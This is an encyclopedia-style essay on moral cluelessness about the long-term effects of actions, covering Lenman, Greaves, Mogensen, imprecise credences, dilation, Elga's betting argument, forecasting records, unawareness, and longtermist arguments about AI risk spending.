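# Cluelessness and imprecise credences about the value of long-term futures

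## What it means to be clueless about the long-run effects of an action

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the inability to tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. An action's near-term effects are often easy to judge, but its effects over the following centuries are impossible to foresee and may well matter more. G. E. Moore worried about this problem in 1903, but the modern discussion mostly starts from James Lenman's article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which uses human ignorance of the far future as an objection to consequentialist ethics.

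### Consequences, expected value and the long term

Objective consequentialism, as standardly stated, is the view that a morally right action is one that has the best consequences (Hájek 2024, *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*). Impartial consequentialists add that everyone's welfare counts the same, whoever they are and whenever they live. But cluelessness is a problem for other moral theories too. As Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral view gives consequences some weight, and it is hard to give weight to something you have no idea about.

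Since nobody knows the outcome of an action beforehand, consequentialists usually fall back on its expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an action A with possible outcomes o₁, …, oₙ,

EV(A) = P(o₁ | A) × V(o₁) + … + P(oₙ | A) × V(oₙ),

where V(o) is the value of an outcome and P(o | A) is its probability if the agent does A. A rescue with a 30 percent chance of saving ten people, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 lives, and so beats a rescue that is certain to save two. The probabilities here are credences, that is, degrees of belief from 0 to 1.

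*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) separates two claims behind it. The first is that differences in actual value between the outcomes people can bring about come overwhelmingly from good and bad events spread over the long run. The second is the same claim about expected value. Both assume that a benefit does not lose importance merely by coming later. The argument rests largely on scale. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if total welfare is what counts, cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. With stakes of that size, a tiny shift in the probability of some lasting, large-scale event can outweigh anything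 a charity can measure.

### Lenman's argument

Lenman's case rests on reproduction. Which child a couple conceives depends on which sperm meets which egg, and a delay of a few seconds can change that. A different child will grow up to do different things, delay different people and have different children. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, retells the story Lenman uses to illustrate this. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its actual consequences, Richard's act of mercy looks like a catastrophe. Most people of that time with any twentieth-century descendants would also have had Hitler among them, because he has something like 2¹⁰⁰ lines of descent from Angie's generation, vastly more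 than the number of people then alive.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break the argument into steps. Actions that change who comes into existence plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects. Many of the most important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones lead to actions that change who exists. The foreseeable consequences of all these actions are therefore a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is almost entirely inscrutable whether any of these acts is right. Hitler's initiating the Holocaust also changed who came into existence, on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist would have to call its wrongness inscrutable. But its wrongness is not inscrutable, so on this argument consequentialism is false.

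One response to cluelessness is to suppose that an action's effects fade over time. J. J. C. Smart compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond, and Moore had earlier suggested something similar. Greaves answers with the example of a person who stops on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point of their journeys at a different time, which delays strangers by a few seconds and alters who meets whom. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and it will be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. That child's later actions matter more than one safe crossing, and the number of altered identities rises with each generation.

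Shiller defends a version of the idea that an action's effects fade, for a world with real chance. If chancy events are everywhere, an action leaves open a huge collection of possible futures, and the collections left open by two alternative actions will resemble each other, like two large random samples from the same population. Richard's mercy may have made Hitler's own birth more likely without raising the probability that someone just like Hitler would be born. This reply requires the laws of nature to be fundamentally chancy, and Shiller leaves open whether they are.

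Greaves uses the theory of random walks to argue that large unforeseen effects are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose an action has n independent remote effects, each as likely to add one unit of value as to subtract one. The expected size of their sum grows in proportion to the square root of n, to about 8 units for 100 effects and about 80 for 10,000. These sums are much larger than a foreseeable advantage of one unit, so Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that either of two actions will in fact turn out better.

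### Simple and complex cluelessness

She does not think this matters much by itself, because an agent can go by expected value instead. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century in countless ways, but for each of them there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her produces the dictator. If the agent gives the two stories in each pair equal credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the benefit of the crossing decides the matter. This is simple cluelessness, in which the unknown effects almost certainly dominate what actually happens but cancel in expectation.

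Lenman had already objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give possibilities equal credence when one's evidence does not favour any of them over the others. Without restrictions, the rule leads to contradictions. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives a credence of 1/2 in red, while dividing them into n colours gives 1/n. Greaves grants that the unrestricted rule fails but argues that some uses of it are sound. People rightly give a credence of 1/2 to heads on a coin they know nothing about, and medical statisticians routinely start from a flat prior, which is an indifference assumption. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction. Joanna Burch-Brown reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different argument. *Clues for consequentialists*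 (2014) argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, whatever our ignorance about distant effects.

Other cases involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not mirror images, because they draw on different evidence about different mechanisms. The fact that both are inconclusive doesn't justify a credence of exactly one half in each.

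*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between the two kinds of case breaks down and that cluelessness is more problematic than Greaves believes. Greaves raises a different doubt, about the unease that would-be donors feel. Choosing a degree course, having children and going to war all involve good reasons on both sides with no obvious way to weigh them against each other, yet most people get on with such decisions, and she regards constant paralysis over them as close to a pathology. Either the donors' unease is excessive too, or her three conditions miss its source. But people may be unable to tell which action has the better consequences whether or not they feel uneasy about it.

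### Two charities

Greaves's main example is distributing bednets to prevent malaria. In a paper published in 2021, Mogensen turned this into a choice between two charities, which later writers have also used. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds insecticide-treated nets in sub-Saharan Africa, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States. A wish costs about $7,500 on average. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. If these were the only effects, giving to the Against Malaria Foundation would clearly be better.

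Saving children also changes how many people there will be, and even the direction of that change is uncertain. More children survive and later have children of their own, but parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer of them. Some of the studies Mogensen surveys show births falling enough to offset the lives saved, and others show a smaller fall. The studies are of different kinds, with different weaknesses, so one cannot simply tally them.

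If the population does grow, it will put more strain on natural resources and other species, and rapid growth may hold back development in the poorest countries. But a larger population also has more inventors, and there is historical evidence that crowding has spurred improvements in food production. Some philosophers hold that additional lives worth living are good in themselves, which would count in favour of growth. Healthier children may also speed up economic growth, though here too the evidence is mixed. Greaves also mentions the political worry that when outsiders pay for front-line health care, governments may provide less of it and citizens may stop demanding it.

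Environmental damage and a changed pace of invention would each affect the probability of human extinction, and nobody can say with confidence whether the total effect would be to raise or lower it. Mogensen reckons that even a shift of one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point may dominate the calculation. So a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. Mogensen does not prove that the evidence is this ambiguous, and concedes that the argument rests largely on intuition.

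### Ranges of probability

The donor could still assign a single probability to every possibility and calculate the expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the correct response. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, defends sharp best guesses, while *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against them. The alternative is an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities used when the evidence doesn't single out one number. The set of probability functions that together describe an agent's beliefs is called the agent's credal set, or representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions.

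*Chilling out on epistemic rationality* (Schoenfield 2012) gives an everyday example in which a detective knows that either Smith or Jones committed a murder. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 blame Smith, who owned the gun and has a criminal past. But Smith has an alibi and Jones has none, Jones's footprints were at the scene, and a lie detector that is right 71 percent of the time points to Jones. The detective has no idea who did it. For illustration, the functions in the detective's credal set might assign probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 to Smith's guilt, so that some make Smith the more likely culprit and others make Jones more likely.

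Actions work the same way. Each probability function p in the credal set yields its own expected value for an action, EVₚ(A). A comparison of two actions is determinate if it comes out the same way on every function, which leaves these possibilities:

- A is determinately better than B if EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every p in the set.
- A and B are equally good if EVₚ(A) = EVₚ(B) for every p in the set.
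- The comparison is indeterminate if EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for some p in the set and EVₚ(A) < EVₚ(B) for another.

This is Mogensen's standard for "better". Kollin and colleagues use a slightly more lenient one, on which A is better if no function ranks it below B and at least one ranks it above B. In these terms, cluelessness is indeterminacy about which of two actions has better total consequences.

### Why indeterminate does not mean equal

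An indeterminate comparison between two options is different from a tie, which one could settle by tossing a coin. Greaves mentions Buridan's ass, which in the old philosophers' tale starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. The ass was foolish, since either option will do when the two are known to be equal. Philosophers distinguish an indeterminate comparison from a tie with a test called mild sweetening, in which one adds a small bonus to one option and checks whether that option is now better, as it would be if the two had been tied.

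Suppose the detective learns that 69 eyewitnesses blamed Smith, not 68. Every function in the credal set now gives Smith's guilt a slightly higher probability, so the range becomes, say, 0.31 to 0.71, but the detective still has no idea who did it. With a coin one takes to be fair, by contrast, the slightest evidence of a bias towards heads raises the credence in heads from 0.5 to, say, 0.51, which makes heads the better bet. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes preferences that follow the same pattern as the detective's credences. A person may have no preference between A and B, prefer a slightly improved A+ to A, and still have no preference between A+ and B. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) discusses Ruth Chang's well-known example of a person torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. A slightly higher salary for lawyers would not settle the choice for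 this person, though it would for someone who was indifferent.

If the difference EVₚ(A) − EVₚ(B) is 0 on every function, a bonus of 1 unit for A raises it to 1 on every function and makes A determinately better. If the difference instead ranges from −20 on one function to +30 on another, the same bonus shifts the range to −19 to +31, and the comparison is still indeterminate. Only a bonus of more than 20 would make A better on every function. The donor's choice is of this second kind. If the malaria charity found a way to save one more child with the same gift, that would be a real improvement, but the comparison with Make-A-Wish could still be indeterminate, because far-future effects make the difference in expected value vary across functions by much more than the value of one life.

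Getting an answer would require narrowing that spread or leaving something out of the sum. An obvious candidate is the good that the future may hold. The donor's comparison could go either way partly because of uncertainty about whether extra happy lives add value and how much a long and flourishing future would be worth. People with a suffering-focused view, who give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, have a reason to set those questions aside and compare actions only by the harm they cause or prevent. Would that narrower comparison be determinate?

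## Whether to use one probability or a range

The question of what to count only comes up for someone whose beliefs about the future span a range of probabilities. A donor comparing two charities with a single probability function has one expected value for each, so one charity ranks higher unless the values are exactly equal. Leaving out the good that the future may hold would change those values, but the donor could already compare the charities without doing so. The donor therefore has to decide whether a single function is the right way to describe beliefs about the distant future before asking what to count.

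### Why someone might want a range

Suppose the donor's credence that a larger population would make human extinction more likely is 0.31. The evidence would support 0.34 just as well. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives a purer example. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A passer-by guessing whether the next object will be toothpaste has no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from, so 54 percent seems as arbitrary as 18 or 91. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence settles so little. A range such as 10 to 80 percent seems a more honest answer, although Elga goes on to reject ranges.

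This argument from arbitrariness is weaker than it first seems because, as Elga points out, one can hold that a rational person always has sharp credences and still allow that several different sharp credences are reasonable on the same evidence. On that view, 0.31 and 0.34 are both reasonable. The remaining discomfort is that, in practice, two donors with the same evidence and values may have to give to different charities, though neither can name anything the other has overlooked.

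James Joyce's argument for using a range starts from evidence instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with two coins. One has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while the other has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. The evidence is equally balanced between heads and tails for both coins, but there is much more of it for the first. A single probability function gives heads a credence of 0.5 for either coin. Joyce thinks people should keep every probability function that their evidence does not exclude, which leaves a credence of 0.5 for the first coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the second.

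Defenders of single numbers answer that the difference shows up in how a credence would respond to new evidence. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head moves the credence in heads from 0.5 to about 0.505. For the untried coin, the first head moves it from 0.5 to 0.67. The *Encyclopedia* entry grants this, but objects that the difference in responsiveness cannot explain why someone might prefer to bet on the familiar coin. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, a stronger example, holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single probability function fits both. With a set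 of functions on which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, both preferences make sense as a dislike of unknown odds. This is fairly weak support for ranges, because some experiments suggest that such choices are less common than people used to think, and those who make them may suspect that the bet is rigged.

The evidential argument is stronger when the evidence covers the parts of a question but not how they are related. Suppose a donor is 60 percent sure that a programme will increase the population and 70 percent sure that governments will manage natural resources badly, and the bad outcome requires both. If the donor knows nothing about how the two are related, the probability of both could be anything from 30 to 60 percent. It would be 42 percent if the two were independent, but the donor has no evidence that they are. Forecasts of the far future depend on many such relationships.

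### The case for a best guess

Greaves calls settling on single credences and calculating from them the "sceptical response". On this view, different agents may reach different answers, but consequences can still guide each of them, and none has a rational basis for feeling uneasy about the decision. Mogensen calls this response naive. Lewis agrees that it is too glib as it stands, but thinks the remedy is to think more about the question rather than to use a range of probabilities.

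Lewis's central idea is that a credence can be fragile, meaning that further thought or evidence would probably change it a lot. He imagines a donor who is about to give to the malaria charity when someone points out all the downstream effects. The donor thinks for a few minutes, guesses that these effects balance out, and gives anyway. Acting on that guess would be right if the donor had reached it after a thousand years of thought. The mistake was to stop after a few minutes when so much depended on the answer. On this account, simple cluelessness applies to questions that thinking can't help answer, such as which tiny movement of one's body would prevent a hurricane, while complex cluelessness applies when one's guess is poor but could improve, such as whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future.

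Fragility explains much of the unease that Greaves describes without giving up expected value. It fits less well where the reasons conflict and more thought is unlikely to settle them. Greaves has said in an interview that all the evidence she could gather in a lifetime would clearly not resolve some of these questions. Someone in that position has a guess that isn't well supported and isn't worth much more effort to improve, but they still have to decide how to use it.

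Lewis also objects to ranges themselves. If 999 functions in a credal set rank the malaria charity above Make-A-Wish and one ranks it below, the comparison is indeterminate, so a single function can prevent a verdict. Lewis concedes that this would be sensible if one had no idea which functions were more plausible than others. But people usually do have some idea. Someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7 will often find one figure more reasonable than the other, and a range leaves out that judgment.

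Imprecise credences also face a problem called belief inertia. Suppose the functions in the set agree on how likely some evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. When that evidence comes in, each function multiplies its odds on the hypothesis by the same factor. A factor of 4 changes a range of 0.2 to 0.8 into one of 0.5 to 0.94. But a range of 0 to 1 stays at 0 to 1 whatever the factor, because for every final credence there is some starting credence that leads to it. The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by this, because one can't expect much from a model of complete ignorance. Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should start from the full range.

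Avoiding the full range solves the problem with the coin but not Lewis's version of it. Suppose several studies and then a systematic review find that saving children's lives increases the population. A few functions in the donor's set might change so little in response to this evidence that they still assign the claim a probability below one half. They aren't obviously unreasonable, since reviews are sometimes wrong. The evidence on whether a larger population raises the risk of extinction will be far weaker. Lewis thinks it would be ad hoc to exclude functions merely because they respond so little to evidence. Anyone who uses a range therefore needs some independent reason for keeping or dropping a function.

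### White's painted coin

Roger White objected in 2010 that evidence can widen a range of probabilities when it should make no difference. Let X be a claim you know nothing about, so that your credence in it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The friend paints over the original markings but not the writing, so you can't tell which side is heads, and then tosses the coin. It lands with "X" facing up. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

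Before the toss, the probability of heads was 0.5 on every function. The coin shows "X" if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. On a function that gives X a probability of x, the probability that the coin shows "X" is ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½. The probability of heads given that "X" is showing is therefore ½x ÷ ½ = x. If the coin shows "not X" instead, the probability of heads is 1 − x.

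| Probability of X | Heads, before the toss | Heads, if "X" is showing | Heads, if "not X" is showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Your credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.9, whichever side is showing. This widening is called dilation. White finds it absurd for two reasons. First, a message about an unknown X seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. Second, the reflection principle holds that your present credences should match the ones you expect to have later. If you already know you will end up with the range 0.1 to 0.9, the principle seems to require that range now, even though you know the coin is fair.

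The table also contains the reply. The writing is irrelevant only on the function that gives X a probability of exactly 0.5, and someone who knows nothing about X has no reason to favour that function. On every other function, the writing is evidence about the coin. Each function also satisfies the reflection principle by itself. In the bottom row, for example, the credence in heads will rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. Your state of belief after seeing "X" differs from your state after seeing "not X", even though the two final ranges look identical, because the functions move in opposite directions in the two cases.

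I. J. Good proved that a person with precise credences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, but dilation undermines that result for ranges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have recovered only part of it. Dilation also shows that a narrow range does not always mean plenty of evidence, since the credence in heads was sharp before the toss only because the coin was symmetrical. These are real problems, but they do not show that the range itself was a mistake.

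### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is about action. Suppose your credence that it will rain tomorrow runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and you care only about money. You know in advance that someone will offer you two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If p is the probability of rain, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which falls from $12.50 at p = 0.1 to −$5 at p = 0.8. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which rises from −$7.50 to $10 over the same range. Each bet looks optional on its own, but accepting both guarantees a profit of $5 whether or not it rains, so it would be foolish to turn both down. Someone with a single credence would accept at least one, because bet A is worth taking whenever p is below 0.6 and bet B whenever p is above 0.4.

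One could defend imprecise credences by requiring a person who rejects bet A to accept bet B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and has an imprecise credence about rain. Bet B offers her the same possible payoffs whether or not she has already turned down bet A. If she may refuse B when it is the only bet on offer, Elga sees no reason why she may not also refuse it after turning down A. Elga concludes from the failure of this and similar repairs that perfectly rational people have sharp credences.

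Elga's argument has not held up in its original form. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of decision rule for imprecise credences forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele note that the same rule gives odd advice in other cases, and they would let people refuse both bets. They add that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and treats our mixed intuitions about such sequences as evidence for imprecise credences. Elga's bets, like related money-pump arguments, challenge the choice of decision rule, and a rule can be faulty even when the beliefs it is applied to are reasonable.

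### Do precise forecasts do better?

Lewis's most practical argument is that precise guesses have a good record. In December 2017 a forecasting site posted a question on whether any EU country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of many of the 27 countries involved, but within a day he put the probability at 10 percent. No such referendum followed.

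The site grades forecasts by Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question adds up the squared errors on the two answers. Lewis's forecast scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 across all his questions, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone whose range for the referendum ran from 5 to 60 percent could not have said whether an even-money bet against it was worth taking, and would have passed up a favorable bet. Lewis adds that rounding precise forecasts into broad bands makes them less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. He argues that predicting the far future also involves long chains of doubtful inference, so quick guesses about it should beat chance too.

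Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essay *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that showing precise forecasts beat random ones doesn't show that they beat ranges, because a range is not the same as a number picked at random. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters' precise figures may capture information that a very wide range would miss. But whether their skill extends to the far future is a further judgement, which may itself be highly uncertain. Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance by about five years out. A decision about the far future also combines many estimates, so modest imprecision in each can add up to a large imprecision in the total. And a track record that supports forecasts to two decimal places doesn't help when the decision depends on the third or the sixth.

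DiGiovanni also objects to the standard of "doing better". If it means better actual results, nobody has such results for the long-run effects of today's choices, as Lewis admits. If it means better expected results, calculating them requires a probability function, and the precise agent's own function will favour the precise agent's choices. Comparing the two approaches on a large collection of test problems would require judging how closely each problem resembles the real decision, which again requires the disputed probabilities. Each way of making the claim definite either goes beyond the evidence or assumes that there is a correct set of precise probabilities.

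Ranges and single numbers are also hard to grade on the same scale. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means people expect to do best only by reporting their actual credence. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use an impossibility theorem to argue that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise credences. This is awkward for Joyce, who wants to judge credences by their accuracy and also to allow ranges. The forecasting record is still a good reason not to have very wide ranges about next year's politics, but there is no such record for events centuries away.

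### Putting weights on the set

If some functions in the set seem more plausible than others, the donor could give each a weight and take the average. This would produce a single function and use the impressions that Lewis doesn't want to waste, but the donor would have to choose the weights. Suppose, to simplify the donor's earlier problem, that the set has just two functions. On one the malaria charity is better than Make-A-Wish by 30 units, and on the other it is worse by 20. If the first gets a weight of w, the average difference is 30w − 20(1 − w) = 50w − 20, which favours the malaria charity if w is above 0.4. So the donor needs to know whether w is 0.39 or 0.41. But each function stands for one way of weighing the evidence, and the donor used a set because the evidence didn't settle how to weigh it. Choosing w would mean settling that same question, and putting further weights on the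 possible values of w only postpones it.

Weighting both ends of a range equally is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how one sets up the problem. Suppose a harm requires two steps, where the first has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and so does the second given the first. The probability of the harm then ranges from 0.04 to 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. Taking the midpoint of each step first instead gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A precaution worth taking only if the harm is at least 30 percent likely would therefore be justified on the first calculation but not the second. Elga, who is on the opposite side of the debate, agrees that using midpoints doesn't solve the problem. With a range of 10 to 80 percent, a ticket that pays $100 if the stranger pulls out more toothpaste would be worth exactly $45, and anyone who objects to a credence of exactly 45 percent should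 object to that price too.

DiGiovanni questions whether intuition can supply the weights, using the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might give an advantage to less careful developers. Someone forced to guess might say that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe. Even if that is the best single answer, DiGiovanni argues, it doesn't follow that giving it is better than declining to answer. Having to act doesn't require a single probability either. People who can't tell which option has the better total consequences can choose on other moral grounds, and their choice is then not evidence of a hidden credence.

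Ranges are also partly arbitrary, since it is hard to justify choosing 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.22 to 0.79. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are vague and claims only that using a range reduces the arbitrariness. Lewis thinks a range makes it worse, because adding one extreme probability function to a set can overturn a verdict, while giving that function a small weight in an average would hardly affect the verdict. Both are right about some cases. The exact endpoints don't matter if every reasonable range gives the same verdict, or the same lack of one. But if a slight shift in the endpoints would change the verdict, choosing them matters as much as choosing a best guess would.

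### Living with a single number

Someone who keeps to one number always has an answer, and the answer can be extremely sensitive. Suppose a gift does 1 unit of good now and also has some lasting effect, worth either plus or minus a million units. If q is the probability that the lasting effect is good, the expected value of the gift is

1 + 1,000,000 × (2q − 1).

The gift is worth +1 at q = 0.5 and −1 at q = 0.499999, so lowering q by one millionth turns a good gift into a harmful one. Two donors who put q at 0.51 and 0.49 would hardly notice that they disagreed, yet one should value the gift at about +20,000 and the other at about −20,000.

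Lewis can accept all this. He says that such decisions should be made on the balance of probabilities, and that a tentative guess can decide the matter when there is nothing else to go on. He also recommends checking whether the verdict holds under other reasonable guesses. This is close to what someone with a range does, since both check whether a set of probability functions agree. They differ only when the functions disagree. Lewis would then still act on his best guess, while the other person would call the comparison indeterminate. For the gift above, a range of 0.51 to 0.55 for q makes giving determinately better and a range of 0.49 to 0.55 does not, so whether giving is determinately better depends on how wide the range should be.

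## How wide the range should be when many outcomes are unforeseen

When people plan for next month, the possibilities they know about mostly settle how wide their range of probabilities should be. The far future also includes possibilities nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that these make the range so wide that no action is determinately better for the world as a whole than any other.

### Unawareness and the catch-all

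A person may be unaware of an outcome because they have never thought of it, or they may have thought of it too coarsely to judge how good or bad it would be. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), give the example of a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether the rent will go up. If the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, that adds a new possibility, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion. If the tenant then realises that interest rates might rise, the existing possibilities split into finer ones, which they call refinement. Larger oversights take the same forms. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal looked like a workable alternative, and the people who made the choice had no idea that the climate was a reason to avoid coal.

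One way to allow for unforeseen outcomes is to add a "catch-all" to the list, meaning "anything I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of every other way the world might be. They think people can sensibly use a more modest catch-all, which covers the sorts of surprise they suspect they have overlooked. Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour it under every foreseen outcome and still reject it because they expect the unforeseen ones to be bad. They might expect this because major new technologies have often disrupted nature and society in unforeseen ways.

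The philosopher Joe Roussos, who raised the problem of unawareness for longtermists in a 2021 talk, asked how anyone can put a value on the catch-all. Past technologies offer some guide to what geoengineering might do over fifty years. But nobody has observed the total consequences of a technology over many thousands of years, so a longtermist has no comparable cases to learn from.

### Expected value under unawareness

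DiGiovanni evaluates each option under every defensible way of filling in the missing detail. The first step is to break each outcome one can describe, and the catch-all, into more specific versions that are detailed enough to have a definite value. Since the evidence doesn't settle how likely each version is, the credal set contains many probability functions over them. Each function p gives option A an ordinary expected value, EVₚ(A), and the unawareness-inclusive expected value of A is the set of all these numbers. As before, A is better than B only if EVₚ(A) > EVₚ(B) for every p in the credal set. A can pass this test even when the two options' ranges are wide and overlap. If A does everything B does and also provides one extra unit of good, with no further effects, then A's expected value is higher by 1 under every function, however much the functions disagree about everything else.

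Geoengineering shows how the two forms of unawareness combine. Suppose the policy-maker gives an 80 percent probability to "temperatures fall as planned" and 20 percent to the catch-all, and scores doing nothing as 0. The planned outcome has a good version, worth +30, in which countries go on cutting their emissions, and a bad version, worth −20, in which they stop. If s is the probability of the good version given that temperatures fall, and v is the average value of the catch-all, the expected value of going ahead is

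0.8 × (50s − 20) + 0.2v.

| Probability of the good version (s) | Value of the catch-all (v) | Expected value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | 0 | 2 to 12 |
| 0.6 | −30 to 20 | 2 to 12 |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | −30 to 20 | −4 to 16 |

Going ahead is determinately better if only s or only v is imprecise. If both are imprecise and the set contains every combination of their values, the comparison is indeterminate.

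DiGiovanni gives two reasons for expecting the real ranges to be very wide. One is that people notice the possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, rather than a random selection, so the possibilities they know about may be a misleading guide to the rest. For instance, someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help a hostile system gain power. There is no established way to calculate whether that person should now expect the remaining surprises to be worse as well, or by how much.

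The other reason is that dividing the future into finer categories soon becomes unmanageable. Ten yes-or-no questions about how AI develops produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, each of which needs a probability and a value. And each combination still covers futures that range from very good to very bad.

### The argument in three premises

In 2026 DiGiovanni restated the case for cluelessness as an argument with three premises:

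- The normative premise is that preferring A to B for the sake of the overall good requires a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
- The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting the idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with it.
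- The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that concern for the overall good never justifies preferring one action to another. People may still have other moral reasons to prefer one, such as honesty or loyalty.

Under the normative premise, one may follow a rule of thumb such as "prevent disasters" only if one has some reason to think that following it leads to better total consequences. A critic could reply that options can be compared without totalling their consequences. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow without first surveying every conceivable obstacle, because they understand the mechanism and know of nothing that would stop it. Perhaps a donor may likewise act on a good reason until someone produces a stronger opposing one. But the sunrise prediction has also been right every day so far.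 A donor who has good grounds to think that the undiscovered reasons matter more than the known one cannot ignore them so easily.

The conceptual premise rejects both precise expected values for actions and the idea that people should always make a best-guess comparison, even one without numbers. Philosophers have argued over precise values for decades, while DiGiovanni regards best guesses and the normative premise as less settled. The empirical premise is about the width of the range, and it is very broad, because a single pair of actions that people could compare would make it false.

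### Greaves and MacAskill on AI risk

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that spending on AI safety does far more expected good than distributing bednets. They assume that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Even on their most restricted estimate of the future population, every $100 would then be as valuable as saving 100 lives.

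Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness calls for a new kind of decision theory. They argue that a coarse description of an outcome leaves out information, but so does ordinary uncertainty, and what it is rational to do depends on the information one has. People can cover missing outcomes with a catch-all. There may also be better options that nobody has thought of, but people can still compare the options they know about. Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can affect which probabilities are reasonable, and say they already took this into account in their own figures.

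DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty, the trade-offs are at least clear. If A saves one more life than B in one scenario, B saves two more than A in another, and the first scenario is three times as likely, then A is better in expectation. When the scenarios are too vague to say how many lives are at stake, we can't do that calculation without first judging what the vague descriptions contain. Adding a catch-all to the list doesn't tell us how to make that judgement. Greaves and MacAskill may still be right that expected value reasoning applies under unawareness, but their case then depends on how reasonable their numbers are.

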